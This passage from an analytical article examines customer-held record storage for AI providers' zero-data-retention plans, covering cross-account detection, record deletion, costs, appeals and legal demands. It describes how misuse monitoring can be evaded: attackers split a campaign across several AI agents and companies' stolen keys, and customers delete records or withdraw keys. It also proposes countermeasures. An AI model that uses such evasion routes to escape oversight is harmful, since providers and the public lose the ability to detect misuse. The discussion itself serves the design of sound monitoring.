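Attackers may divide their work among many accounts. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic cited a campaign against roughly 50 organisations, in which the attackers split tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If all the agents belonged to one EFS customer, the software could examine their sessions together.

If the attackers instead used keys stolen from ten companies, the evidence would be in ten separate stores, each with its own set of keys. Both providers mention detecting coordination across accounts, but neither announcement says that its software compares different customers' records. A bank would probably object to having its records compared with those of other customers. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested grouped similar conversations from different accounts, which would be impossible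 if it could read only one customer's text at a time.

Each provider could still compare alerts across customers. Ten customers with the same unusual category of alert on the same night would be worth investigating, and the network addresses might match. But this works only if the part of the campaign at each company is suspicious enough to trigger its own alert, and splitting the campaign makes that much less likely.

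Protected hardware might get around this by letting one attested program read all customers' records together and send out only alerts. The customers would have to agree on the program, and a flaw in it would expose all of them at once. Neither provider has announced such a scheme.

### Deleted records and withdrawn keys

A customer who controls the storage can normally delete the records, so one under suspicion might erase them or make them unreadable by withdrawing the key. The announcements do not explain what would happen then. Metz reports that EFS customers must keep their records for 30 days, whereas The Stack wrote in September that customers could store the records under their own retention policies. If customers could choose any period, a very short one, such as an hour, would defeat the purpose of the system.

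The software would presumably detect that it could no longer open the records. The provider could then stop answering the customer's requests until access returned. This pause would be proportionate because customers also withdraw keys for good reasons, such as a suspected break-in. It would prevent further misuse but would not recover the old text.

Selective deletion is harder to notice. A customer could delete the ten conversations that prove an attack and leave thousands of others. The provider could detect this by keeping a Merkle root of the records. Many cloud services also have a write-once setting that blocks deletion for a fixed time. The two announcements require neither measure. The protected format that Exame describes might stop a customer's employee from finding the incriminating records, unless a Safety Case had already supplied the record identifiers.

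Honest customers also need to delete records. If a policyholder asks the insurer to erase their personal data, the insurer may be unable to find that data in records its staff cannot read. European data protection law normally gives a company one month to respond, so automatic deletion after 30 days may solve the problem in many cases, but not if the insurer has set the records aside for an investigation.

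### Is it still zero data retention?

MindStudio, a software company, argues in a blog post that EFS is not ZDR as most business buyers understand the term, because Anthropic's software still reads the text. It suggests calling it "zero data custody" instead, since Anthropic does not hold the records but keeps a standing permission to read them. OpenAI's design is open to the same criticism, since its automated systems also read stored text.

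Storing prompts for 30 days lets the provider examine them again with new software and for new purposes. Under ordinary ZDR, a model reads each prompt to answer it and classifiers check every request, but the software has only one chance to examine the text. If the text is stored, a government could order the provider to search it for a person's name, or a future owner of the company could decide to look for business secrets.

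Customers can limit this in ways they could not when the provider held the text. They can watch for unexpected use of their keys, cut off access, and go back to an older model that does not require storage. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that endorsed EFS, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic selected that endorsement, but a bank has its own reasons to be careful with its customers' records.

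Whether the arrangement is acceptable depends mostly on what a customer is worried about. A law firm whose rules forbid outsiders from reading a client's file may be satisfied if no person at Anthropic can open it. A company that distrusts the provider gains much less, unless it can verify the software. Attestation and an independent review of the source code would help that company more than further promises about staff access.

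### Costs that move to the customer

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and says it does not affect model prices or rate limits. The customer pays its cloud provider for storage and for reading, writing and moving the data. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage, and a rough estimate supports this. If the insurer sends a million requests a month and each record takes up 20 KB, it needs 20 GB of storage, which costs 40 cents a month at two cents per gigabyte. Writing a million separate records at half a cent per thousand would add $5.

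Reviewers cost far more. Help Net Security told security managers at regulated firms that they were now responsible for staffing the alert queue. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. A large bank already has such a team, but a small medical practice might have to pay an outside company to read the alerts, and would then be sharing patients' records with a different outsider.

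Customers may also face more false alarms. In June, Anthropic wanted the retained text partly to correct classifiers that blocked harmless questions. Exame reports that Anthropic will not use EFS records to train models or classifiers. Customers can report mistaken flags, but without the text Anthropic may struggle to find out why they occurred. A customer that wants the error fixed has a reason to volunteer an example, even if it chose EFS to avoid sharing anything.

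Appeals have a similar drawback. If OpenAI suspends the insurer because of a severe alert, the insurer can see the full alert and its own records, but the person hearing the appeal may see only the alert's category and severity. The insurer can describe the conversations in general terms and hope that OpenAI believes it, or hand over policyholders' details to get its service back. An independent reviewer, bound to secrecy and acceptable to both sides, could read the conversations and report only whether the flag was correct, but neither company has announced one.

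Legal demands for the records also go to the customer that holds them. Ordinary ZDR kept customers' text out of the New York preservation order, but a customer with EFS has stored records in its own cloud account. If a policyholder sues the insurer over a rejected claim, the court could order the insurer to stop the 30-day deletion and produce the relevant records. The insurer might need Anthropic's help to produce them if its staff cannot read the format.

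This has an advantage for the customer. A party that wants the text has more reason to approach the insurer directly, so the insurer is more likely to learn of the demand and be able to contest it. The insurer can also use the records to defend itself. But it will find it harder to claim ignorance, because the Safety Cases will record when it received each warning, and its reports to Anthropic will record what it did about them.
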